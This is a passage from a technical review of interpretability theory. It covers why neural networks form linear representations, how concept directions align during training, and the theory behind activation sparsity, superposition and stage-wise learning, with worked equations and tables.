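*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) combines the training objective with the frequency of directions in the data. It considers a model that must compress a fixed set of possible directions into a space with too few dimensions. In the simplest case, where the directions are orthogonal, whether the model preserves a direction depends on how common it is in the data multiplied by how useful it is for predicting the next token. The preserved directions also became the most linearly readable in synthetic tests, trained transformers and published language models. Outside the simplest case, the theory determines a subspace but not the individual features within it, so it would not justify labelling each direction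 separately.

Frequency may still not be the cause. Lee and colleagues list as open questions whether co-occurrence is the only factor and whether the relationship is more than a correlation. The words in pairs that frequently occur together are also more common individually and appear in more varied sentences than the words in rare pairs. Training several models on text that differs only in how often chosen facts appear would separate the effect of frequency from the effects of these other differences.

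### Do linear connections require linear features?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* attributes linear structure to the architecture. The unembedding and the part of an attention head that determines what information it copies each read the residual stream through a fixed linear map. The paper's central theorem, Invariant Subspace Necessity, states that any feature communicated through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

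Whether this is really a necessity depends on the definition of a communicable feature. A feature $f$ counts as communicable through a linear map $W$ if it appears in more than one context and there is a fixed vector $\varphi$ such that

$$\varphi^\top W\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation vector and $g$ assigns a number to each value of the feature. But $\varphi^\top W$ is just a fixed list of weights, one for each coordinate of the activation. The definition therefore already assumes that one linear probe can read the feature in every context. The proof adds that two contexts with the same value must have the same dot product with those weights, and it builds the subspace from this fact. The theorem is true, but it derives linearity from linearity, and nothing in it shows that a transformer must make any particular feature communicable in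 this sense.

A transformer also has components that can decode nonlinear features. In the Othello network, for example, an MLP block could compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, although linear probes could not reliably recover the colour. Attention heads compute their attention scores by taking the dot product of two vectors, and the paper acknowledges that features used in this way may be an exception.

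In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent, which is still above chance. The probe did succeed in some runs, where the numbers formed circular patterns. With a linear output layer, the probe would have succeeded whenever the network did, because the output layer is itself a linear probe.

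The researchers conclude that only linear readers constrain representations. In an ordinary transformer, every layer except the last has at least one MLP block after it, so the experiment suggests that linear structure is optional in those layers. The researchers also present the experiment as an alternative to the theory of Jiang and colleagues, but it does not contradict that theory. The theorems are about the vector that enters the final linear step, and in this experiment that vector lies inside the MLP.

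A second argument in the paper applies the reasoning behind superposition to the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, tokens have to share directions. If few features matter in each context and many tokens have features in common, the most efficient arrangement is to build each token's vector from shared feature directions. This is a plausible explanation of why directions are reused, but it assumes sparsity, and a shared direction need not correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

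The paper also predicts that the vector for a word such as "France" points in the same direction as the vectors for passages that describe France without naming it. In Llama 3 8B, between 86 and 98 per cent of attention heads fitted the prediction, depending on the dataset. The best head sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84 per cent accuracy, using only the vectors of the class names. The researchers chose that head from about a thousand because it scored highest, so the figure is somewhat inflated. The result is evidence that these features have stable directions, but it doesn't rule out that the stability comes from the training data.

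### Theorems about the last layer, evidence from the middle

The theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues cover only the last step of a transformer, while probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They cite Skean and colleagues (2025) for one explanation of why middle layers often provide better representations in general, but they know of no explanation for why those representations should be more linear.

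Part of the mismatch may arise because the theory and the probing studies look at different kinds of features. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, a concept is a property of the next word, such as whether it is female or French. Most probing studies look for properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment or whether a statement is true. Such a property matters at the last layer only to the extent that it changes the next word, so the theorems give no reason to expect a clean direction for it there or anywhere else. A fair comparison would follow one next-word concept through all the layers.

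The other explanations do not account for linear structure in the middle layers either. The theory of word embeddings describes vectors that do not depend on context, which in a transformer exist only at the input. The architectural argument applies at every depth, but only to features that are already linearly readable. Merullo and colleagues connect a middle layer to the last one, but they measure a linear map between two vectors, which can exist without a direction for any single concept. Lee and colleagues also mention a 2023 suggestion by Henighan and Olah that networks tend to store information where they can retrieve it easily. This would help explain linear structure in the middle layers, where many later components still have to read what earlier ones wrote, but Lee and colleagues consider it largely speculative.

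Statistics about pairs of words can explain why the months form a circle, but not how a model uses context to place an ambiguous word on it. In word embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because the same vector also has to represent the verb. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from one layer to the next. Karkada and colleagues say that no theory yet explains how this happens.

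## How linear directions form during training

Jiang and colleagues proved that the difference vectors for a concept become parallel if training continues long enough. Real training runs are finite, and the difference vectors in real networks are seldom fully parallel. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) tracked these directions throughout training in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

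### Two concepts in a linear network

The network learns about objects with two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), and sees each of the four combinations equally often. Its first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix to produce a representation. Its second layer, the readout, multiplies the representation by another matrix to produce the output. Neither layer applies a nonlinear function. Training reduces the squared error between the output and a target, plus a penalty on large readout weights.

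A researcher can measure the direction for shape in two contexts. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives $u_{\text{red}}$, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives $u_{\text{blue}}$. The abstraction score is the cosine similarity between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}$$

A score of 1 means shape has the same direction in both colours, which is the subspace notion of linear representation. A score of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

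The four class averages always split into four components:

$$\mu(s,c) = m_0 + s\,m_S + c\,m_C + sc\,m_{SC}$$

Here $s$ is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and $c$ is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The signal, $m_S$, is the part of shape's effect that is the same in both colours. The interaction, $m_{SC}$, is the part that reverses when the colour changes. The shape direction is therefore $2(m_S + m_{SC})$ among red objects and $2(m_S - m_{SC})$ among blue ones. If the signal and the interaction are at right angles, the score depends only on the ratio of their squared lengths:

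$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|m_{SC}\|^2}{\|m_S\|^2}$$

The score is 1 when there is no interaction and 0 when the interaction is as strong as the signal. The inputs and the targets each have their own ratio, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. $\nu_y$ is zero if the target consists of one label for shape and one for colour, and positive if it also depends on the combination, for example through an extra label for objects that are either red squares or blue circles.

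### From alignment to probe accuracy

The score matters in practice because researchers fit a probe on one kind of input and then use it on others. Suppose a probe uses $u_{\text{red}}$ to tell squares from circles. Yang and colleagues show that its error rate on blue objects is approximately

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of blue objects of one shape along the probe's direction. If the averages for blue squares and blue circles are $4\sigma$ apart, the probe makes 2 per cent errors when the score is 1, 15 per cent when it is 0.52, and 50 per cent when it is 0. At −0.5 it is wrong 84 per cent of the time, because it tends to label squares as circles. Lampinen and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind when the margin of their factuality probe became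 negative during a conversation.

The formula assumes that the probe's threshold lies midway between the two blue averages. Finding that midpoint requires some information about blue objects, so a probe transferred without that information could do worse.

### Two assumptions that make training solvable

Yang and colleagues assume that the readout is always the best possible one for the current representation, as if it learned far faster than the first layer. They compared this simplified version with ordinary training in simulations from 12 random starting points. The results differed early in training, when the score peaked in the simplified version, but were similar later.

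They also assume two-factor symmetry, which means that exchanging the labels "square" and "circle", or "red" and "blue", leaves the pattern of dot products between examples unchanged. This holds if the four components are at right angles. Together with the equal class sizes, the symmetry assumption excludes data with correlated concepts, such as a collection where most squares are red.

Under these assumptions each component of the representation grows independently. Let $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_{SC}$ be the strengths of the signal and the interaction, measured as squared size, and let $\lambda^x$ and $\lambda^y$ be the corresponding strengths in the inputs and targets. For either component $m$,

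$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_m^x\,\lambda_m^y\,\lambda_m}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on the readout. The equation for the score follows:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = (1-\alpha^2)\,\lambda_S^x\,\lambda_S^M\,(1 - \nu_x\nu_M)$$

$$\lambda_S^M = \frac{\gamma\lambda_S^y}{(1+\gamma\lambda_S)^2}, \qquad \nu_M = \nu_y\left(\frac{1+\gamma\lambda_S}{1+\gamma\lambda_{SC}}\right)^2$$

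$M$ denotes the targets, with each component weighted by how much the network can still gain from strengthening it. The score rises while $\nu_x\nu_M$ is below 1 and falls while it is above 1. As the signal becomes large, the network gains less from strengthening it further, so $\nu_M$ increases and the interaction may start to grow faster in relative terms.

### Where the score ends

A small component grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\lambda^x\lambda^y$. Once it is large, its growth slows and its strength becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda^x\lambda^y\,t}$. The ratio of interaction to signal therefore approaches $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, and the score approaches

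$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

The score ends at 1 if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, as when a network has separate labels for shape and colour. The law therefore agrees with earlier theorems in which alignment becomes perfect.

Suppose instead that $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.2$. The inputs then have a score of 0.33 and the targets 0.67. The square root of $\nu_x \nu_y$ is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, so the representation ends with a score of about 0.52.

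If every layer amplifies a given component equally, the final ratio in the last hidden layer of a network with $L$ hidden layers is $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$. With nine hidden layers, the score in the example rises from 0.37 in the first to 0.52 in the fifth and about 0.64 in the ninth. Adding more layers brings the last layer's score closer to the targets' score of 0.67. Depth raises the score only because the targets are more aligned than the inputs. If the values of $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ were swapped, the last layer's score would be 0.37 with nine hidden layers and 0.52 with one.

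The theory predicts a steady change from the first layer to the last, so it doesn't explain why probing and steering in language models tend to work best in the middle layers.

### A long plateau before the fall

The size of the initial weights doesn't affect the final score, but it strongly affects the path training takes to reach it. The table gives the exact solution for the one-layer example from two starting points, one with weights a thousandth the size of the other's. In one unit of time, a small signal grows by a factor of about 2.7.

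| Training time | Score with small initial weights | Score with large initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Both networks start at the inputs' score, because random weights preserve the geometry of the inputs on average. With small weights, the signal and the interaction both grow exponentially at first, but the interaction grows at a tenth of the rate, since $\nu_x\nu_y = 0.1$. The signal reaches a strength of 1 (in units of $1/\gamma$) after about 16 units of time, and the interaction after about 170. For most of the time in between, the representation contains shape but almost no interaction, so the score is close to 1. The interaction catches up later, when the signal's growth has slowed.

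Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $\nu_x\nu_y$ is positive but below 1 and the score starts below its final value. As the initial weights shrink towards zero, the peak approaches 1 and the plateau lengthens, but only logarithmically. In the example, the score stays above 0.95 until about time 143, and initial weights ten times smaller would extend the plateau by about 50 units.

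Theorists call training from small initial weights "rich" because the representation changes a great deal. They call training from large initial weights "lazy" because the representation stays close to its random starting point and the network learns mainly by adjusting the readout. In the lazy limit, the score never rises noticeably above its final value.

A single checkpoint can therefore mislead. A researcher who examined the small-weights network at time 100 would conclude that shape has one direction, but at time 1,000 would find a score of 0.59. The score drops even though the loss falls throughout, because the network is learning the interaction that the targets contain. Relying on the final law can also mislead, because a training run may stop long before that law applies.

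The plateau comes early in training, where the assumption of an optimal readout is least accurate. But Yang and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on images in the ordinary way, and its score did not simply rise either. It levelled off well below 1.

### How nonlinear functions weaken alignment

Adding a nonlinear function can create interaction where there was none. Suppose one neuron computes $s + c$ and another computes $s - c$.

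| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, before ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Second neuron, before ReLU | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| First neuron, after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second neuron, after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, the difference between squares and circles is $(2, 2)$ in both colours, and the score is 1. After the ReLU, the difference is $(2, 0)$ for red objects and $(0, 2)$ for blue ones, and the score is 0. In a very wide layer with random weights and the same two equally strong properties, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.47.

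Yang and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, in which the nonlinear function multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1. This holds for ReLU, leaky ReLU and erf, a smooth S-shaped function. Erf would leave the example above unchanged because it treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, but it weakens alignment when the neurons' values already contain some interaction.

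The choice of activation function also affects where training ends. Networks with erf stay close to the linear law under suitable conditions. With ReLU, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. If the targets contain no interaction, a linear network's score always ends at 1. Such targets are not enough to make a ReLU network represent a concept linearly, because under some further symmetry assumptions its score ends at 1 only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. If $\nu_x$ is 2.7, the score measured before the ReLU ends at about 0.2, and for very large $\nu_x$ it approaches −1.

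### Tests in trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions outside the solved model by training small image-recognition networks (ResNets) on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres from the 3dshapes dataset. The floor, wall, size and viewing angle varied at random. Averaged over 20 runs, the highest score during training fell as the initial weights got larger, and the final score rose with the number of layers. In the deepest network, which had eight blocks, the final score also rose from each block to the next. The agreement is encouraging because these networks violate most of the theory's assumptions, but it covers only the direction of each effect. The researchers also chose how much interaction the targets contained.

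If nonlinear functions weaken alignment, removing one from a trained model should strengthen alignment. Yang and colleagues tested this in DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model. Both use smooth variants of ReLU in their MLP blocks. Replacing the function with the identity in the MLP block of any one of DINOv3's 24 layers raised or preserved the score for shape just after that block.

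The Gemma experiment used 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Each concept's score was the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors of its word pairs. Removing the nonlinearity in the last MLP block raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The average accuracy of linear probes on held-out word pairs rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent, with a drop for only one concept, French–Spanish.

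Alignment improves consistently, but accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points, which is less than one extra correct word per concept with 80 test words per probe. The theorem compares values just before and after a nonlinear function, whereas the experiment measured Gemma's residual stream, where the MLP's output is added to everything from earlier layers. Shrinking or deleting the whole MLP output would be a useful control, because a weaker last block might raise alignment for reasons unrelated to nonlinearity.

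Gemma's scores also show that a probe can succeed when the difference vectors are only weakly aligned. An average similarity of 0.207 between pairs means that each pair's difference vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.47 with the average of all 80. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of the variation between words, which helps explain how a probe can reach 94 per cent accuracy.

### A truth direction that appears after memorisation

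The solved model's inputs already contain the concept. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a concept that the network has to construct, namely whether a statement is true. They suggest that language models learn it because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

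Their artificial data consist of sequences with two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that recognises the first attribute as wrong can stop expecting the correct second one. With many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by the binary entropy of $\rho$:

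$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

Recognising a false statement requires comparing the subject with the attribute, and a linear function of the sum of their vectors cannot do this. Adding the vectors for "France" and "Paris" to those for "Italy" and "Rome" gives the same total as adding "France" and "Rome" to "Italy" and "Paris". A linear function therefore gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so it cannot score both true statements higher than both false ones.

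Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer makes true and false statements linearly separable through its normalisation step, which divides each vector by its length. In the simplest version, the model adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts a vector for the attribute it reads. If the two attributes match, the vectors largely cancel and leave a shorter one. For example, if the resulting vector has length 2 for a true statement and 4 for a false one, a coordinate that equals 1 in both becomes 0.5 for the true statement and 0.25 for the false one after normalisation, so a linear probe can separate them. The researchers prove that, in their simplified model, no linear separator exists at the first attribute without normalisation.

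A one-layer model with all its parameters trained and $\rho = 0.99$ memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model began to lower the probability of the memorised answer in false sequences. It makes sense that memorisation came first, because a model can't recognise a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. The delay was longer when false sequences were rarer. Small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on pairs of simple English sentences, also memorised first and formed the truth direction later.

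### Gradual change in language models

The same development was much less abrupt in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of the model, measuring at each one how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a linear probe predicted whether the preceding statements were true. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
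|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorising, so the two phases overlap. The measurements are also noisy. The untrained model scored well below chance, and the probe score dipped from 0.84 to 0.78 late in training before recovering. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in this model, where the direction becomes readable gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible way for such a direction to form, and Pythia probably uses a different or additional mechanism.

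The difference may arise because training keeps introducing new facts to a large model. If each group of facts produced an abrupt change at a different time, the average across groups would look smooth. Measuring the probe's accuracy on each group separately across checkpoints would test this.

Fu and colleagues also found gradual change when they tracked a transformer's number representations through pretraining. The strength of the periodic patterns and the accuracy of linear probes for remainders rose together. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, by contrast, can show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

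Training details that Yang and colleagues' theory does not include also affect which representations become linearly readable. Fu and colleagues' transformer scored 85 out of 100 for remainders after division by 10 when trained with the Muon optimiser, but only 72 with AdamW. Swapping numbers between texts, which breaks the link between a number and the words around it, lowered the score to 29. The LSTM that had failed completely began to learn readable representations when the researchers added residual connections, which make each layer add to a running vector, as in a transformer.

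These trajectories all measure how well a probe works on the same kind of data it was trained on. Such a probe can keep improving while a concept's directions in different contexts diverge, so the trajectories don't test the predicted rise and fall of the abstraction score. A direct test would measure the angle between the concept's directions in two contexts at many checkpoints.

### What the solved model leaves out

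A linear network can only strengthen or weaken components that its inputs already contain. It could not form Ravfogel and colleagues' truth direction, because the sum of a subject's vector and an attribute's vector has no such component. Yang and colleagues' theory therefore explains how well a concept's directions align, but not how a network constructs a new concept.

It also has no attention, which can determine whether a direction forms. In Ravfogel and colleagues' simplest model, where attention is fixed, a truth direction appears even if every training sequence is true. When attention is trained too, the model learns to ignore the first statement in such data, and no truth direction forms.

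With two concepts, shape has one direction for each colour. With ten yes-or-no concepts, it would have one for each of the 512 combinations of the other nine, and many kinds of interaction could make these directions differ. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that, for any number of concepts, alignment in the last layer is perfect at the best possible solution. That proof doesn't describe how the network changes during training, and neither theory covers superposition.

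The exact results apply to deep linear networks or to very wide two-layer nonlinear networks, while language models are both deep and nonlinear. Language models also minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, and their targets are words drawn from a distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that $\nu_y$ may be substantial in that setting. To predict the final score for a concept such as gender, a researcher would first have to estimate $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ from text, where gender correlates with many other properties and the symmetry assumption fails.

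## What theories of training say about sparsity and locality

Yang and colleagues' solved model predicts how well a concept's directions align. No comparable theory predicts that features will be active on few inputs or that circuits will occupy few components. Researchers have instead derived related properties of trained networks, such as learning in stages, silent neurons, and neurons that each compute one part of a calculation.

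### Learning one mode at a time

The classic result concerns deep linear networks. As Simon and colleagues recount, Saxe and colleagues solved their training in 2014 for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably chosen starting weights. The solution divides the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. Let $a$ be how much of a mode a two-layer network has learned. If both layers start with equal weights for the mode, then

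$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

The factor $a$ appears because the two layers multiply each other. While both are close to zero, changing either one barely affects the output, so learning starts slowly. Apart from the factor of 2, the equation is the same as the one for the patterns in word embeddings. Suppose a task has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001.

| Training time | Strong mode | Weak mode |
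|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

At time 2 the network has almost finished learning the strong mode and has hardly begun the weak one. Its weights are then close to rank one, so the network does little more than detect one input pattern and produce one output pattern.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove a version for random starting weights of size $\epsilon$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two largest strengths. When the weights for the strongest mode reach a size of about 1, the weights for the others are only about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.01 for strengths of 3 and 1, but 0.5 for strengths of 10 and 9, in which case the two stages merge.

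A low-rank network need not have sparse features. In a rank-one network with a hundred hidden neurons, every neuron computes a multiple of the same number, so all hundred are active on any input that contains the pattern. If every input contains the pattern, the network has a single feature that is always on. The modes are also not tied to particular neurons, because mixing the hidden neurons with any invertible matrix and undoing the mixing in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. If the task has many modes, the low rank is also temporary, since the network later learns the rest.

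### From modes to neurons and attention heads

Zhang and colleagues extend the account to other architectures by counting units, which can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that a network slides across an image). They prove that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one, for example by keeping its spare units at zero, and that when the narrow network's gradient is zero, the wide network's can be zero too. The wide network is then typically at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so remain identical. A network that behaves like a narrower one therefore continues to do so unless something disturbs it.

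When training starts from small weights, it can leave each saddle point of the loss along a path that adds only one effective unit to the network. The loss then stays level, drops, and levels off again. A ReLU network, for example, first learns a function with few kinks and adds more later.

In linear networks the stages arise because modes grow at different speeds, and all the units take part in each mode. The units compete, however, if their outputs depend on the square of their weights. This includes simplified attention heads with separate keys and queries and no softmax. The simplest equation for such a competition is $dv/dt = v^2$, with the solution

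$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}$$

If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, at time 99 the first has reached 1 and the second is still at 0.038. One unit comes to perform a part of the task while the others remain small.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this competition as an alternation between two steps. At first all units are dormant, with weights close to zero. Each dormant unit's weights turn towards the direction that most reduces the remaining error, until one unit grows large enough to affect the output and becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the units that are still dormant repeat the process. They applied this scheme to a one-layer attention model that predicts the output for a new input from example pairs of inputs and outputs. The heads learn one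 principal component of the inputs each, in turn, starting with the component along which the inputs vary most.

This is probably the closest theory has come to deriving locality, because each component of the solution ends up in a particular head. The random starting weights determine which head. The separation weakens with more heads because the largest starting values are closer together. With starting values of 0.0100 and 0.0099, the second unit would already be at 0.5 when the first reached 1. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that adding heads shortens the plateaus.

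Their results about saddles and identical units hold for deep networks, but their analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Networks with large random starting weights generally skip the stages, and tanh networks probably do too. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, along the best direction for the first escape from zero, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$ exceeds every other by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, which is 2 in the sixteenth layer.

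Language models also acquire abilities in a fairly regular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order in which tasks reached a fixed accuracy was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and they usually learned tasks that combine two skills after learning each skill separately. The agreement disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy relative to each model's eventual best. These are also stages in behaviour, and a new ability need not correspond to a new unit.

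### Why so few neurons fire

Few neurons in a trained transformer's MLP blocks are active at once. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured this in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. About half of the neurons were active on a typical token before training, as expected from random weights, and 2.7 per cent were active afterwards. Individual neurons were also rarely active, with about 93.5 per cent of those in the first layer firing on less than a tenth of tokens. This matches the assumption on Simon and colleagues' list, except that their assumption is about features and this finding is about neurons.

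Sparse firing appears even when the data contain no features to find, so it cannot be evidence that a network has found sparse features in its data. One would expect the sparsity to come from the data, since any given text involves only a few of the things a model knows about. Li and colleagues tested this by training an image model on random labels, and then on images of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in every layer were active. When the supply of random images and labels was endless, so that the model could not memorise its data, the share of active neurons in the middle layers rose to about 10 to 20 per cent.

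Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in training itself, and they prove a result about the first step. Suppose the last layer multiplies each neuron's activation $p_j$ by a random vector $v_j$, adds the results and compares the sum with a target $y$. With squared error, the gradient for an active neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j p_j v_j - y\Big)$$

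where the sum runs over the active neurons. At the start of training the vectors are independent of one another and of the target, so on average every term vanishes except $p_i\|v_i\|^2$, which is positive. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce the activation of every active neuron. At this stage, the neurons contribute only noise, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to make them quieter. After the first step the vectors depend on the targets and the proof no longer applies, although the measured activity continues to fall for some time.

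Other explanations cover more of training but need special conditions, such as noise added to the inputs or an optimiser that deliberately looks for flat regions of the loss. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, aim to cover deep networks and ordinary training. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and the noise in gradient descent tends to drive networks towards such minima. A silent ReLU neuron contributes to flatness, because small changes to its weights have no effect. For ReLU networks Peng and colleagues derive an equality, which they summarise as

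$$\text{share of active neurons} = \frac{\text{flatness measure}}{\|\text{MLP inputs}\|^2 \times |\text{gradients}|^2}$$

A lower flatness measure means a flatter minimum. The equality holds throughout training, but it does not by itself explain why the ratio falls. Peng and colleagues found in their measurements that the denominator grows faster than the numerator, but nobody has derived that growth. They also tested the relationship with architectural changes meant to lower the ratio, and activity became at least 36 per cent sparser in relative terms.

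The theory fits current language models less well, because most use smooth functions instead of ReLU and their neurons are almost never exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured how many of the smallest activations they could set to zero while keeping 99 per cent of a model's accuracy. They could generally remove a larger share from larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but the share also varied considerably between tasks.

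Even a complete theory of inactive neurons would not establish how often features are active, because a neuron that fires on 3 per cent of tokens may respond to several unrelated properties. A feature may also be spread over many neurons that fire for other reasons as well.

### How superposition develops during training

The toy model of superposition contains explicit features, so researchers can follow them during training. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the two-dimensional version in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They found that training tends to move from simple, high-loss arrangements of the features to more complex, lower-loss ones, much as in stage-wise learning.

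The final arrangement can depend on chance. Take the earlier case of two features that share one dimension, leave out the bias, and assume the features are so rare that they are never active together. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be their weights. If the weights start with opposite signs, the ReLU removes all interference and they grow to 1 and −1, which stores both features perfectly. If they start with the same sign, gradient descent follows

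$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 4w_1(1 - w_1^2 - w_2^2), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 4w_2(1 - w_1^2 - w_2^2)$$

Both weights grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant, and training stops once $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. The total error is then the same as if the model had dropped one feature. A perfect solution exists, but the weights cannot reach it unless one passes through zero. With random starting signs, half of training runs end this way. In more dimensions, the two directions can turn away from each other, which makes this outcome easier to avoid.

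Lecomte and colleagues argue that a similar accident causes some neurons to respond to unrelated features. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens both connections, even if other neurons are free. If 100 features each started on a randomly chosen neuron out of 1,000, about five pairs of features would share a neuron.

Correlations in the data can change which arrangement is best. If the two features in the example always occur together, weights of 1 and −1 cancel and the model reads both features as absent. Two equal weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$ give a sum of $\sqrt{2}$, from which the model reads both features exactly. Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that when features are correlated, such overlap can help a model instead of only adding noise. The geometry that training produces therefore depends on which features occur together as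 well as on how rare they are. In all these models, though, training determines only where the network puts a feature, since the data determine how often it is active.

### Modular addition and the single-frequency neuron

The most detailed derivation of a mechanism is for modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solves this task with waves, treating addition as rotation around a circle. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network might learn this method rather than others that work equally well.

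The network has one hidden layer of quadratic neurons. Each neuron has a weight $u_a$ for each value of the first number, $v_b$ for each value of the second and $w_c$ for each possible answer, and it adds $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the score of answer $c$. The margin is the smallest difference, over all pairs of numbers, between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. By an earlier theorem, if training includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the best possible network has the largest margin for its total weight size, so the task is to find that network.

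Morwani and colleagues first replace the worst case with an average over all pairs of numbers and all wrong answers. This average is a sum with one term per neuron, so they can optimise each neuron separately. Expanding the square $(u_a + v_b)^2$ gives $u_a^2 + v_b^2 + 2u_av_b$. The first two terms each depend on only one of the numbers, so they carry no information about the sum and average out, leaving only the product term.

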